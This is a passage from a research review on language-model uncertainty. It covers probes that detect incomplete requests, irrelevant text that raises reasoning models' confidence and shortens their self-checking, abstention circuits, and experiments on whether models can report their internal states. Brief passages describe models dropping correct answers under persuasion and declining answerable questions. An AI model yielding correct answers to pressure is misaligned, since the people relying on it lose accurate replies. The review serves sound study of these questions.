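Ordinary confidence could not replace the signals inside the model. On the Reddit questions, probabilities taken from the models' answers were barely better than guessing at detecting false assumptions. On SelfAware, these probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well in most models, but they barely distinguished wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions.

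### From single questions to conversations

Missing information can arrive later in a conversation, so a useful signal has to change at the right turn. *Knowing When Not to Answer* presents a benchmark of 423 conversations in which a user reveals a maths problem, a small programming task or the contents of a data record one fact at a time. A rule labels each of the 1,661 turns as incomplete until the user has supplied every necessary fact. In about a fifth of the conversations, this happens before the last turn, so a model can't just wait for the end. Eight team members checked the original 504 conversations and found that some listed unnecessary facts as essential. The team repaired what it could and dropped 81 conversations.

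Probes trained on single questions did badly on multi-turn conversations. At the middle and later layers, where they had worked best, their AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55 in three of the four models tested. They classified the request as complete one to two turns too early in 74% to 98% of conversations. A system that relied on them would stop asking questions while facts were still missing.

Probes trained on the conversations themselves scored 0.925 to 0.935. But a turn's position relative to the length of the conversation predicted the label just as well, at 0.934, because most early turns are incomplete and most late turns are complete. To remove much of the effect of position, the researchers compared only turns with the same number, such as all the third turns. The probes then averaged 0.79 to 0.81, and a word-count classifier using only the user's messages scored 0.79.

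The probes provide no evidence that the hidden states add anything to what a simple classifier can learn from the text. The models could still have a signal for incomplete requests, because the user's words reveal a good deal about what is missing, and even a model that tracked this perfectly would be responding to those words.

### Letting a probe decide when to ask

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can often tell that a question is ambiguous when asked, yet rarely request clarification on their own, and even less often when the prompt includes retrieved text. A probe could compensate by signaling when the model should ask for missing details.

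In the *Knowing When Not to Answer* experiment, software converted the probe's score into a probability that the request was incomplete. If the probability was at least 0.5, the software prompted the model to ask one question about the most important missing fact. A simulated user then gave the relevant fact, or said there were no further details if none were left to reveal.

In one conversation, a user gives Qwen3.5 9B a problem about a muffin sale piece by piece. In the full problem, there are 6 trays of 12 muffins, a quarter of the muffins go to charity, and the rest sell for $2 each, raising $108. The user first mentions only the 6 trays. The probe's probability is 0.995, and the model asks how many muffins are on a tray. After the user says 12, the probability is 0.793, and the model asks the price. After the user gives the price, the probability falls to 0.345, although the user hasn't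 mentioned the donation, and the model answers $144. When the user then mentions the donation, the model corrects its answer to $108.

The probe's timing was good overall. Between 74% and 88% of the questions it triggered came at turns when something really was missing, compared with 54% to 58% when the software chose turns at random. It caught 68% to 90% of the incomplete turns. But this did not reliably produce more correct final answers:

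| How the model handled the conversation | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies | 0.764 | 0.598 | 0.506 | 0.811 |
| Questions at random turns | 0.510 | 0.537 | 0.300 | 0.584 |
| Questions triggered by the probe | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.584 | 0.853 |
| Questions triggered by the true labels | 0.721 | 0.681 | 0.660 | 0.861 |
| Questions until the user has no facts left | 0.820 | 0.719 | 0.754 | 0.915 |
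| Recap of the user's messages before the final answer | 0.837 | 0.825 | 0.631 | 0.856 |

Compared with ordinary replies, the probe raised the share of conversations that ended successfully for Granite and Gemma, made no clear difference for Ministral, and lowered it for Qwen. It did significantly worse than a recap for Qwen and Granite.

Using the probe lowered Qwen's success from 0.764 with ordinary replies to 0.693. The probe's mistakes explain only part of this loss, because replacing it with the true labels raised success only to 0.721. Even a perfect detector of incomplete requests would therefore have left Qwen worse off than no intervention. A recap, which needs no detector, raised success to 0.837.

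Something must therefore go wrong after the software correctly identifies a gap. One problem is that in 62% to 77% of the conversations with a probe, the model asked at least one question that none of the remaining facts could answer. The models also did better when the software kept them asking until the user had no facts left, well past the point where the request was labeled complete. Perhaps they benefited from facts that the labels treat as optional, or perhaps some requests were labeled complete too soon.

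The gains were also small because answering too early did little harm here. The probe cut the share of conversations with a premature answer from 98% to 43% in Qwen, but conversations with such an answer ended successfully about as often as those without. The models usually revised their answers, as Qwen did with the muffins. In the experiments by Laban and colleagues, early guesses seemed to do lasting damage. The conversations here were only three to five turns long, and the user answered direct questions, which may explain some of the difference.

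The probe also did worse than a simpler method on single questions. Using it to make the models decline instead of asking raised the share of correct responses by 15 to 21 percentage points over ordinary replies, but a one-line instruction in the prompt to abstain beat the probe by 5 to 9 points. The difficulty was setting the threshold. In the two models examined in detail, the probe flagged 94% to 99% of the maths problems, although half were answerable, and none of the questions from SQuAD 2.0. It usually ranked questions within a dataset better than chance, but the score that separates missing from complete information can differ between kinds of text. Lavi and colleagues had to choose a new threshold for each dataset for the same reason.

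A probe is more useful when instructions make a model challenge questions indiscriminately. When Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions in the Reddit questions, it challenged 74% of the questions that had one, but also 57% of those that didn't, and at one point denied that Neosporin is an antibiotic. When Wagner gave the instruction only for questions that a probe had flagged, the model challenged 42% and 14%. Random selection of the same number of questions gave 26% and 20%. Wagner describes the probe's effect as roughly tripling the precision of the challenges, but with equal numbers of both kinds of question, the share of challenges aimed at a real false assumption rose from 56% to 75%. The probe was better than the model at selecting questions to challenge, but more false assumptions went unchallenged.

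### Detecting a mistake without repairing it

Turning detection into better answers is also difficult when no information is missing. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) studied maths problems that contain everything the model needs. Partway through a solution, a "student" model wrote a question to a "teacher", which was usually the same model with the same information. A probe used the student's hidden states before and after the question, but not the teacher's reply, to predict how often the student would reach the right answer. Its Brier score was 0.157 for Qwen3 1.7B and 0.121 for Qwen3 14B, and it predicted best with both hidden states.

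The researchers then used the probe to decide when to intervene. The student drafted several questions, and if the probe gave any of them a low chance of leading to a correct solution, the student asked the teacher the most promising one and rewrote the doubtful step. In one version, a separate model trained to grade reasoning steps helped choose where to check, and 51% of the solutions selected for intervention would otherwise have ended in a wrong answer. The share was 30% when the researchers used the probe alone, on a fixed schedule.

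Yet the interventions hardly changed overall accuracy. In the version with the extra grader, accuracy on the selected problems rose by 0.22 percentage points. It rose by about 7.4 points on problems the student had been getting wrong but fell by about as much on those it had been getting right, so the two effects almost cancelled out. Even on problems the student had got right in all five original attempts, accuracy fell by 13.8 points.

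Luo and colleagues suggest that the model takes a request to ask a question as a sign of doubt, and therefore as a reason to change its answer. Similarly, persuasive messages in the trivia experiments made models abandon correct answers. The teacher's lack of extra information probably matters too, because the student could mostly consult only another copy of itself rather than an independent source.

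### When a signal affects the reply

A probe can detect information that has no effect on the model's reply. Suppose, for example, that a hidden state consisted of just two numbers. The first measures how closely the notice matches the subject of the question, and the second is 1 if the answer is missing and −1 if it is there. The library notice gives h = (3, 1), and a notice with Saturday hours gives h = (3, −1). A probe with w = (0, 1) tells them apart.

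The model itself turns h into scores for possible next tokens. Let d · h be the score for "At", which begins an answer, minus the score for "The", which begins an admission that the hours are missing. With d = (1, 0), the difference is 3 for both notices, so the model begins an answer with equal confidence and the signal has no effect. With d = (1, −0.5), the difference is 2.5 for the first notice and 3.5 for the second. The signal now makes an answer less likely, but it is too weak to stop the model from beginning one. The probe's accuracy is the same for both values of d.

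To test whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and leave the rest of the hidden state alone. They could take two nearly identical documents, only one of which contains the answer to a question, and swap only the components of their hidden states along the probe's direction. If the model relies on that direction, the swap should make it more likely to decline when the document contains the answer and to reply when it doesn't. Swapping the components along a random direction should have neither effect. Erasing the signal is another good test, because it should change the model's replies only if the model was using the signal. Adding a large vector along the probe's direction is weaker evidence, since it only shows that the direction can influence the reply when the signal is much stronger than usual.

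*Knowing When Not to Answer* includes no intervention of this kind, so it can't show whether the models used the information its probes detected. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), probes could detect whether an answer was correct, but steering two models along the probe's direction did not consistently make them more accurate. A model can also answer wrongly even though the right information is present inside it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to pick one value from about 50, and when it picked wrongly, a probe could still recover the right value 74% of the time.

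The most detailed evidence on how a missing answer affects the reply comes from Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions with no known answer and on passages with missing information. Just before each reply, they calculated

Δ = (highest score of any token that begins an answer) − (highest score of any token that begins an abstention)

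A positive Δ predicts that the model will answer, and the sign of Δ matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones (average AUROC 0.81), but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

Each layer of a transformer adds its results to the hidden state, so Δ is approximately a sum of contributions from the feedforward steps and the attention heads, which are the parallel copies of the attention step within a layer. To find which of these parts mattered, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each one and tuned the gates to make the model answer or abstain when it should. They then pushed all the gates towards open or closed and noted which ones resisted, a median of 5%.

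Parts that favoured answering were concentrated in earlier layers, and parts that favoured abstaining came later. On questions that the model declined, the total still moved further towards answering until about 80% of the way through the layers, then turned sharply towards abstaining. On the questions it wrongly answered, this correction came too late or was too small. In the terms of the example, d was closer to (1, −0.5) than to (1, 0).

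Removing the parts of the models that favoured abstaining caused more switches from abstaining to answering (17.1%) than the reverse (7.8%). Moderately amplifying those parts cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplification therefore made the models more cautious but not much better at choosing when to abstain.

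Much of the information needed to choose well was in the parts that favoured answering, which had a stronger effect when an answer was available. Removing them lowered the average AUROC by 0.17. A small network trained on the separate contributions made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of Δ, and wrongly declined only 12.7% of answerable questions. Its advantage fell to an average of 6.9 points on two datasets it had not seen, so some of the gain may come from regularities in the training datasets. Even so, the models' calculations contained enough information for better decisions than the models made, and adding the contributions into one total discarded some of it.

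## Irrelevant text that raises a model's confidence

A model's confidence in a solution should stay the same when only the unrelated text around it changes. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) found that reasoning models tended to give the same reasoning trace a higher confidence rating when the context also contained a long stretch of Shakespeare.

### One problem in four contexts

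Each problem in the study is complete in itself, so nothing else in the context helps to solve it. The researchers presented it in four ways:

- alone
- with a second, independent problem in the same message
- after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, under the heading "Old data"
- as the second turn of a conversation that began with an unrelated problem

They ran five models on IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level maths problems with short answers, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. The models could write up to 80,000 tokens of reasoning and rarely reached the limit. The table gives accuracy and average reasoning tokens when the problem appeared alone and when it came after the Shakespeare.

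| Model | Olympiad, alone | Olympiad, after Shakespeare | GPQA, alone | GPQA, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% (28,771) | 67.8% (16,415) | 85.1% (12,364) | 82.1% (6,939) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% (9,240) | 67.0% (6,252) | 84.1% (3,638) | 82.6% (2,047) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% (24,180) | 64.0% (11,876) | 78.3% (10,762) | 57.6% (3,711) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% (23,090) | 80.3% (19,879) | 89.6% (12,927) | 89.6% (10,922) |
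| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% (29,615) | 70.8% (23,380) | 81.6% (11,121) | 78.0% (7,619) |

All five models wrote less after the Shakespeare and got fewer olympiad problems right. The largest loss was on GPQA, where gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3% to 57.6% as its reasoning shrank by about two thirds. No other model lost more than 3.6 points on GPQA. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller losses for gpt-oss-120b on the same benchmark. The model's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 75.3% with a random document in the context, and to 65.9% with an unrelated chat.

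Adding a second problem lowered the models' scores on the olympiad set by 10 to 20 points, but they had to solve both problems, so the extra text was relevant. After an unrelated turn, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 74% less reasoning on GPQA and lost only 0.9 points of accuracy, so it can't have needed most of the reasoning it left out. The only exception to this shortening was Kimi K2 Thinking, which wrote slightly more on the olympiad problems after an unrelated turn.

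Even a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on MATH-500, an easier set of 500 maths problems, and much longer text shortened it by about half. Mathematical text had a similar effect to literary text. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare's plays with olympiad lemmas and their proofs, the two models they tested wrote slightly less than they had after the plays and were about as accurate.

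### Rating the same reasoning in different contexts

Irrelevant text could raise a model's confidence either directly or by changing its reasoning to reasoning the model is more confident in. Rodionov and colleagues separated these two possibilities by keeping the reasoning fixed.

The experiment used traces that Qwen3-32B had written for MATH-500, with the last 64 tokens of each removed. Each shortened trace appeared in several contexts, with an inserted request for the model to rate its confidence in the partial solution using ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The table shows how often the model chose "Almost certain".

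| Context during the rating | Traces written for the problem alone | Traces written after irrelevant text | Traces written after unrelated turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% | 41.2% | 46.8% |
| 128 irrelevant tokens | 68.0% | 48.2% | 55.5% |
| 16,000 irrelevant tokens | 90.4% | 85.4% | 86.7% |
| Unrelated turns | 78.4% | 64.4% | 70.5% |

For traces written for the problem alone, the share rose from 62.0% to 90.4% when the context included 16,000 irrelevant tokens. The problem and the reasoning were identical word for word, so the added text must have caused the difference. The ratings therefore did not depend only on the quality of the solution.

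The table also shows what happens when the reasoning changes and the context doesn't. Write c(x, r) for the share of top ratings in context x for reasoning r, with 0 for the problem alone and 1 for irrelevant text. The full change is then

c(1, 1) − c(0, 0) = [c(1, 1) − c(0, 1)] + [c(0, 1) − c(0, 0)]

or 85.4 − 62.0 = 44.2 − 20.8, in percentage points. The direct effect of the text on confidence was an increase of 44.2 points. Its effect through the reasoning was a decrease of 20.8, perhaps because the traces written after irrelevant text contained fewer checks. Someone who compared only the two ordinary situations would see a rise of 23.4 points and miss about half of the direct effect.

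This is strong evidence that the ratings are unstable, but it doesn't show that the higher ones were wrong, because Rodionov and colleagues did not compare the ratings with the model's accuracy. Olmo 3 7B, a much smaller model, got about 95% of the MATH-500 problems right, so "Almost certain" may often have been the better rating.

The change was also smaller than it looks from the percentages. The model nearly always chose one of the top two labels, which stand for probabilities of 0.8–0.9 and 0.9–1.0. If each label is counted as the midpoint of its range, the model's average confidence rose only from about 0.91 to 0.94. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 99 instead, the model usually chose 98 or 99, and the share of 99s rose from 85.9% to 90.4%, a statistically reliable but tiny difference.

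A small shift can still matter if software acts on a threshold. Suppose a product rechecks every solution that the model doesn't rate "Almost certain". It would recheck 38% of these traces when the context contains only the problem, but about 10% of the same traces when the context also contains 16,000 irrelevant tokens. A developer who tested the rule only on short prompts would miss this drop.

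When the researchers kept only the first half of each trace, the top rating still became more common, rising from 38.0% to 57.8%. The effect therefore did not depend on the model having nearly finished.

### Ending without another check

Reading the traces would not have revealed the effect. Rodionov and colleagues looked through Qwen3-32B's reasoning for signs that the Shakespeare had confused it and found none. In a few traces, the model dismissed the text and returned to the maths. In one, it wrote that Coriolanus becomes consul and goes into exile, and added that this had nothing to do with the geometry problem.

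Irrelevant text mostly shortened the reasoning after Qwen3-32B's first candidate answer, where reasoning models usually double-check their work. The model stated that answer after an average of 797 tokens when given the problem alone and 698 when irrelevant text came first, a 12% drop. The reasoning after it shrank by 36%, from 2,624 tokens to 1,677.

The researchers again used fixed traces to test whether the context itself suppressed these checks. They cut the last 64 tokens from traces written with irrelevant material present and had the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time when the context contained only the problem, and 46% of the time when it also contained 16,000 irrelevant tokens. Words that often introduce a check were also rarer with the irrelevant tokens. "Wait" fell from 11% of the continuations to 5%, and "but" from 46%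 to 20%.

In one trace, the model had already confirmed in two ways that 196 has nine divisors. From that point, it checked again when given only the problem, but gave its final answer when the context also included 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Nine is correct, so another check would not have improved the answer.

The result was less clear in other models. When Gemma 4 31B continued traces it had written for the problem alone, it finished 35.0% of them in the original context, 35.5% after long irrelevant text, and 56.8% after an unrelated turn. Qwen3.5-27B finished 12.2%, 14.8%, and 18.8% in the same three conditions.

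In Qwen3-32B, higher confidence came with fewer checks. This would happen if the model used its confidence to decide when to stop, but the added text could also have affected confidence and checking separately. Rodionov and colleagues do not explain what happens inside the model. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks. Suppressing the subnetworks associated with planning made the model more likely to finish instead of starting another round of checks. The share of cases in which it ended its reasoning within about 170 tokens rose from 5% to 17%. Irrelevant text might weaken the same planning steps, though these experiments did not test that.

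Stopping sooner can be a good decision. Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 olympiad problems 50 times each on two models and found that irrelevant text did most of its damage on the medium and hard problems. On easy ones, the models mostly skipped unnecessary checks. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) shows that checking can even do harm, because models sometimes reach a right answer and then reason their way to a wrong one. In that study, stopping models as soon as the answer had stayed the same for two steps cut average length from 17.2 steps to 5.1 but raised the rate of harmful overthinking from 10.1% to 14.1%. A confidence signal that shifts with irrelevant text is a poor guide to which answers are worth checking.

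### Getting the lost accuracy back

If missing checks cause the lost accuracy, making the model check again should restore it. Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning traces that the model had written for olympiad problems after irrelevant text, added "Wait, let's check everything again" at the end, and let the model continue with the irrelevant text either kept in the context or removed. Separately, they told the model to use maximum reasoning effort from the start.

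| Olympiad accuracy | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 74.5% | 72.7% |
| After irrelevant text | 67.8% | 67.0% |
| Forced recheck, text still there | 68.5% | 68.3% |
| Forced recheck, text removed | 69.3% | 71.8% |
| Maximum-effort prompt, text still there | 70.5% | 70.9% |

When the irrelevant text remained, the forced recheck recovered about a tenth of Qwen's loss and less than a quarter of Gemma's. After the text was removed, Gemma recovered most of its loss and both models spent longer on the recheck. This suggests that irrelevant text makes models less likely to check and makes their checks less effective. But each percentage point is only four problems, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

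The researchers conclude that prompting is not enough, and the results for reasoning length support this. The maximum-effort prompt made gpt-oss-120b write more in both contexts, but irrelevant text still cut its reasoning by 51%, the same as with the standard prompt. The accuracy results are more mixed. Qwen and Gemma recovered a fair part of the accuracy they had lost, while gpt-oss-120b fell from 64.0% to 61.8%. Qwen improved even though it wrote slightly less than with the standard prompt.

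Fine-tuning almost eliminated the shortening of a model's reasoning after irrelevant text, but accuracy still fell. The researchers trained a version of Olmo 3 7B further on examples with up to 16,000 tokens of unrelated text or conversation added, then tested it on MATH-500 with 32,000 tokens added. Before this training, irrelevant text cut the model's reasoning from 2,671 tokens to 1,908. Afterwards, it cut the reasoning only from 2,869 tokens to 2,806. The loss of accuracy went from 3.1 points to 2.3 after irrelevant text, and from 5.4 to 6.3 after unrelated conversation turns. Shorter reasoning therefore can't be the whole reason for the model's mistakes.

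### Length without distraction

In an earlier study, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found evidence of another cause. They put filler between the evidence and the question in short problems, and separately tested whether models could copy out both exactly. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B copied 97% of the items from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, without error, the same share as without filler. But its accuracy on the questions fell from 63.2% to 39.0%.

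Replacing the essays with blank spaces reduced the loss, but Llama's accuracy still fell from 96% to 48% on a task that required adding three of 50 listed numbers. When Du and colleagues then blocked attention to the filler, so that the model could use only the evidence and the question, accuracy on the same task fell from 97% to 47%. This version differed from the short one only in the distance between the evidence and the question. They suspect that training leaves models less able to handle large distances.

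In one example, a model errs on the side of caution by failing to recognize that it has already stated the information it needs. The task is to find x₂ + 46, given that x₁ is 100 and x₂ equals x₁. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model wrote that x₂ equals 100. A few lines later, it wrote that it didn't have the value of x₂ and concluded that it couldn't solve the problem without more information.

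The larger commercial models were less affected. GPT-4o made no mistakes on the addition task even with 30,000 spaces, though it lost 7 points on school maths, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6. The figures for Claude are hard to use because the paper gives identical results for two different tasks. All five models are now old, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

Du and colleagues did not measure confidence, but their results affect how to interpret *Reasoning Shift*, because long contexts can lower accuracy without any change in self-checking. This may also partly explain why Roig found more fabrication in longer documents. But length alone doesn't explain why the models in *Reasoning Shift* cut their reasoning short. On GPQA, four of the five models wrote less after a single unrelated exchange than after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, though the exchange was presumably far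 shorter.

As a remedy, Du and colleagues propose having the model copy out the relevant evidence, then solve the problem in a new prompt that contains only the copy. With 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method works only if the model copies the right material. It resembles Laban and colleagues' advice to consolidate a conversation and start again.

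### When distractions lower confidence instead

Putting Shakespeare before a maths problem is an artificial distraction, chosen so that a model could recognise it as irrelevant at once. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, studied a more realistic case, in which a search returns the right passage along with two irrelevant ones. The irrelevant passages raised the average stated confidence of two 8-billion-parameter models and made it a worse guide to whether their answers were correct. Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC fell from 0.68 with the right passage alone to between 0.53 and 0.56, depending on the right passage's position, and its calibration error rose from 0.09 to 0.16. The MATH-500 ratings don't establish whether the extra confidence was a mistake, but here it came with worse calibration. However, the models reasoned afresh in each context, so the experiment can't show whether the irrelevant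 passages affected confidence directly or by changing the reasoning.

Distractions that resemble the question can instead lower a model's confidence. Lee and colleagues wrote misleading passages to match each question and added up to ten of them. The more they added, the more evenly the models spread probability over possible next tokens, which the researchers interpret as lower confidence. As the distractions became more similar to the question, the models' reasoning also grew longer and their accuracy fell. The reasoning may grow longer because a model has to work through a passage that seems relevant, whereas it can dismiss an unrelated text, such as a play, in one sentence.

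That explanation fits most of the results but not all. The olympiad lemmas were on the right subject and still shortened the reasoning, perhaps because they were unrelated to the particular problem. In the *NOVA* experiments, on-topic passages raised stated confidence just as irrelevant ones did. Part of the disagreement may come from the measures, since the spread of token probabilities and a model's stated confidence can move in different directions.

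Long conversations can also weaken the link between confidence and accuracy without consistently raising or lowering confidence. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged where earlier material had come from and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. When they had to remember only one item, higher confidence went with more accurate judgements. Over longer conversations, accuracy no longer predicted confidence, which depended mostly on which model was answering. When the models received feedback along the way, they were very slightly more confident in their wrong judgements than in their right ones.

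## Whether models can report what is happening inside them

A user who gives a chat model a news article may want to know whether the article changed the model's answer. The model can reply that it relied on the article or on its training, but this reply is a real report only if it depends on what happened in the model's hidden states. To test this, some researchers calculate a label from the hidden states and ask the model to supply it. Others change the hidden states and ask the model whether it detects anything.

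### Two capitals in the hidden states

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models factual questions along with false claims about the answers. In one prompt, they told the model that New York is the capital of France according to the Encyclopedia Britannica, then asked what the capital of France is. The models wrote out brief reasoning before they answered, and the researchers measured how strongly "Paris" and "New York" were present in the hidden states during that reasoning.

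To do this, they took a hidden state from the reasoning and inserted it into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They then let the model continue writing. If the continuation mentioned Paris, the hidden state scored 1 for Paris, and otherwise it scored 0. The average score is what they call the belief dominance of Paris:

BD(Paris) = (1 / TL) Σₜ Σₗ s(t, l)

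Here s(t, l) is the score of the hidden state at token t and layer l, T is the number of tokens and L is the number of layers. Suppose the reasoning has two tokens and the model has three layers, which makes six hidden states. If three of them yield Paris and two yield New York, the score is 0.50 for Paris and 0.33 for New York.

"Belief" is a loose term for what this measures, because a hidden state that yields "not Paris" also counts towards Paris. Still, the difference between the two scores predicted the final answer in 90% of cases, compared with 73% for counting mentions of each answer in the written reasoning. The false answer also scored higher, relative to the true one, when the prompt attributed the claim to Britannica than when it attributed it to an anonymous Reddit post.

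In 64% of the cases where a model answered correctly despite the false claim, the false answer had still been strongly present in the hidden states during the reasoning, but it had left no trace in the token scores by the time the model answered. If a model could report its hidden states, users would therefore learn something that the reply alone does not show.

### Asking the model for the score

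To test whether models can make such a report, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues sorted the scores into low, middle and high. They showed the model 30 labeled questions, ten for each label, and asked it to label new ones. One version of the test used scores for the true answer (Paris), and another used scores for the claim in the context (New York). The prompt described the label only as a score for the activation of the model's "brain", so the model had to work out from the examples what to report.

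Llama 3 70B gave the right label 46% of the time for the true answer and 54% for the claim. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% and 42% of the time. Guessing randomly among the three labels would be right 33% of the time, but the labels were not equally common in the test questions, which makes raw accuracy hard to interpret.

The researchers also looked for signs that the models were using their own hidden states. On questions where Llama's and Gemma's scores differed, each model predicted its own labels better than it predicted the other's. This suggests that the reports drew on something specific to each model, though that could be as simple as the model's familiarity with each name.

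In another test, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues left the text unchanged and added a hidden state carrying the false answer. Gemma then rated the false answer "high" 47% of the time, up from 17%. Adding a hidden state about something unrelated had little effect, so Gemma's rating depended on the content of the hidden states. However, they acknowledge that ordinary processing could explain the shift without any second-order representation (a state about another of the model's internal states).

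They also tested whether a conflict between the two answers affects what the model does. Some prompts told Llama to trust the user over its own knowledge if the two conflicted. It gave the user's false answer in 39% of the cases with the least internal conflict and 53% of those with the most. When the prompt told it to trust its own knowledge, those figures were 11% and 7%. So the model followed the instruction more often when both answers were strongly present.

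To test whether the conflict caused this, they strengthened both answers in the hidden states of replies that were originally correct. The final answer switched to the false one in 10.3% of cases when the instruction favoured the user, and in 1.4% when it favoured the model's own knowledge. They take this difference as a sign that the model tracks conflict and uses it. But a model told to trust the user may already be closer to switching. If so, the same intervention would make it switch more often even if it wasn't tracking conflict.

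### Labels for sentences

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues adapted their reporting task from Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*. Applied to the same example, the original method would begin with a set of sentences such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is New York". The researchers would run each sentence through the model, average its hidden states into a single list h, and choose a direction w. The label would be

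1 if w · h > c, and 0 otherwise

where c is a cut-off. If w happened to separate true sentences from false ones, the Paris sentence would get a 1 and the New York sentence a 0. The model would then read many labelled sentences and label a new one, such as "The capital of Italy is Chicago". It might do this by monitoring its hidden states along w, but it could also just notice that all the sentences labelled 0 are false.

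The sentences in the study described moral and immoral behaviour. For some tests, Ji-An and colleagues chose w by fitting a probe to tell the two apart. For others, they used principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the hidden states vary along them. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose with the number of examples. It was highest for the probe's direction and higher for the first principal components than for later ones, but always well below what the hidden states would have allowed. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can report only a small part of what their hidden states contain.

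### What the words alone predict

The models did best on the direction with the clearest meaning, which a reader of the sentences could also guess most easily. Singh and colleagues tested whether the labels in both studies require privileged access, meaning access to internal states that the input does not reveal.

In the capital of France example, they gave a simple classifier only the model's vectors for "France" and "New York" before any layer had processed them. The classifier had no information about the question, the source of the claim or even the existence of a conflict. The table compares its accuracy with the models' accuracy, first on the original mix of labels and then on a test set with equal numbers of each label.

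| Label | Model, original mix | Classifier, original mix | Model, equal mix | Classifier, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, true answer | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Llama, claim in context | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Gemma, true answer | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Gemma, claim in context | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The classifier matched or beat the models every time. Llama's best result, 0.54, dropped to 0.39 once the labels were equally common. Singh and colleagues suspect the classifier uses simple properties of the names, such as how common they are. A model has presumably read about France far more often than about a minor television series, so a false claim about France may affect it less.

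The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the classifier learned from 450 examples and the models saw only 30. The classifier also used vectors that belong to the model, although each word has the same vector in every context. So the result shows that the models could have gotten their answers from the words, not that they did. That possibility undercuts accuracy as evidence of privileged access.

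In the experiment with moral sentences, a classifier that used only the initial word vectors predicted the labels for the first principal component at least as well as the model did with the same number of examples. Singh and colleagues also shuffled the moral labels before fitting the probe. The resulting direction exists in the hidden states but no longer matches any meaning in the sentences, and the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have scored by always giving the most common label.

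I find the word-based classifier more damaging than the shuffled labels. A model might have access to directions it uses in its own processing and still be unable to report an arbitrary one, and Ji-An and colleagues had already found that most directions are hard to report. But if a classifier can predict even the labels that models report well from the words alone, these experiments can't establish that the models consulted their hidden states.

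### Adding a concept to the hidden states

Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the hidden states while leaving the text alone. Lindsey did this with Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and first published the study in October 2025.

To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's hidden states just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average of its hidden states for the same request about other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials he added the bread vector to the model's hidden states, starting just before the question, and in others he added nothing.

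At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. None of the standard Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Zero in 100 is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, still far below 20%.

Naming the injected concept is less impressive than detecting the injection, because adding a bread vector makes a model more likely to write about bread anyway. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to detect something before it mentioned the concept, when its own reply could not yet have revealed the injection. In some failed trials, the model mentioned the concept without reporting an injection. For example, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

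An injection might also make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions to which the answer is no, and the injections did not make the model say yes more often. He also tried a prompt that invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without claiming to have detected it. The detection rate was 18%, about the same as before.

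The warning about injected thoughts made a large difference. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

### Words placed in the model's own turn

Lindsey also ran a test that didn't mention injections. He showed Claude a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but wrote Claude's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether Claude had meant to say that. Claude usually replied that it was an accident.

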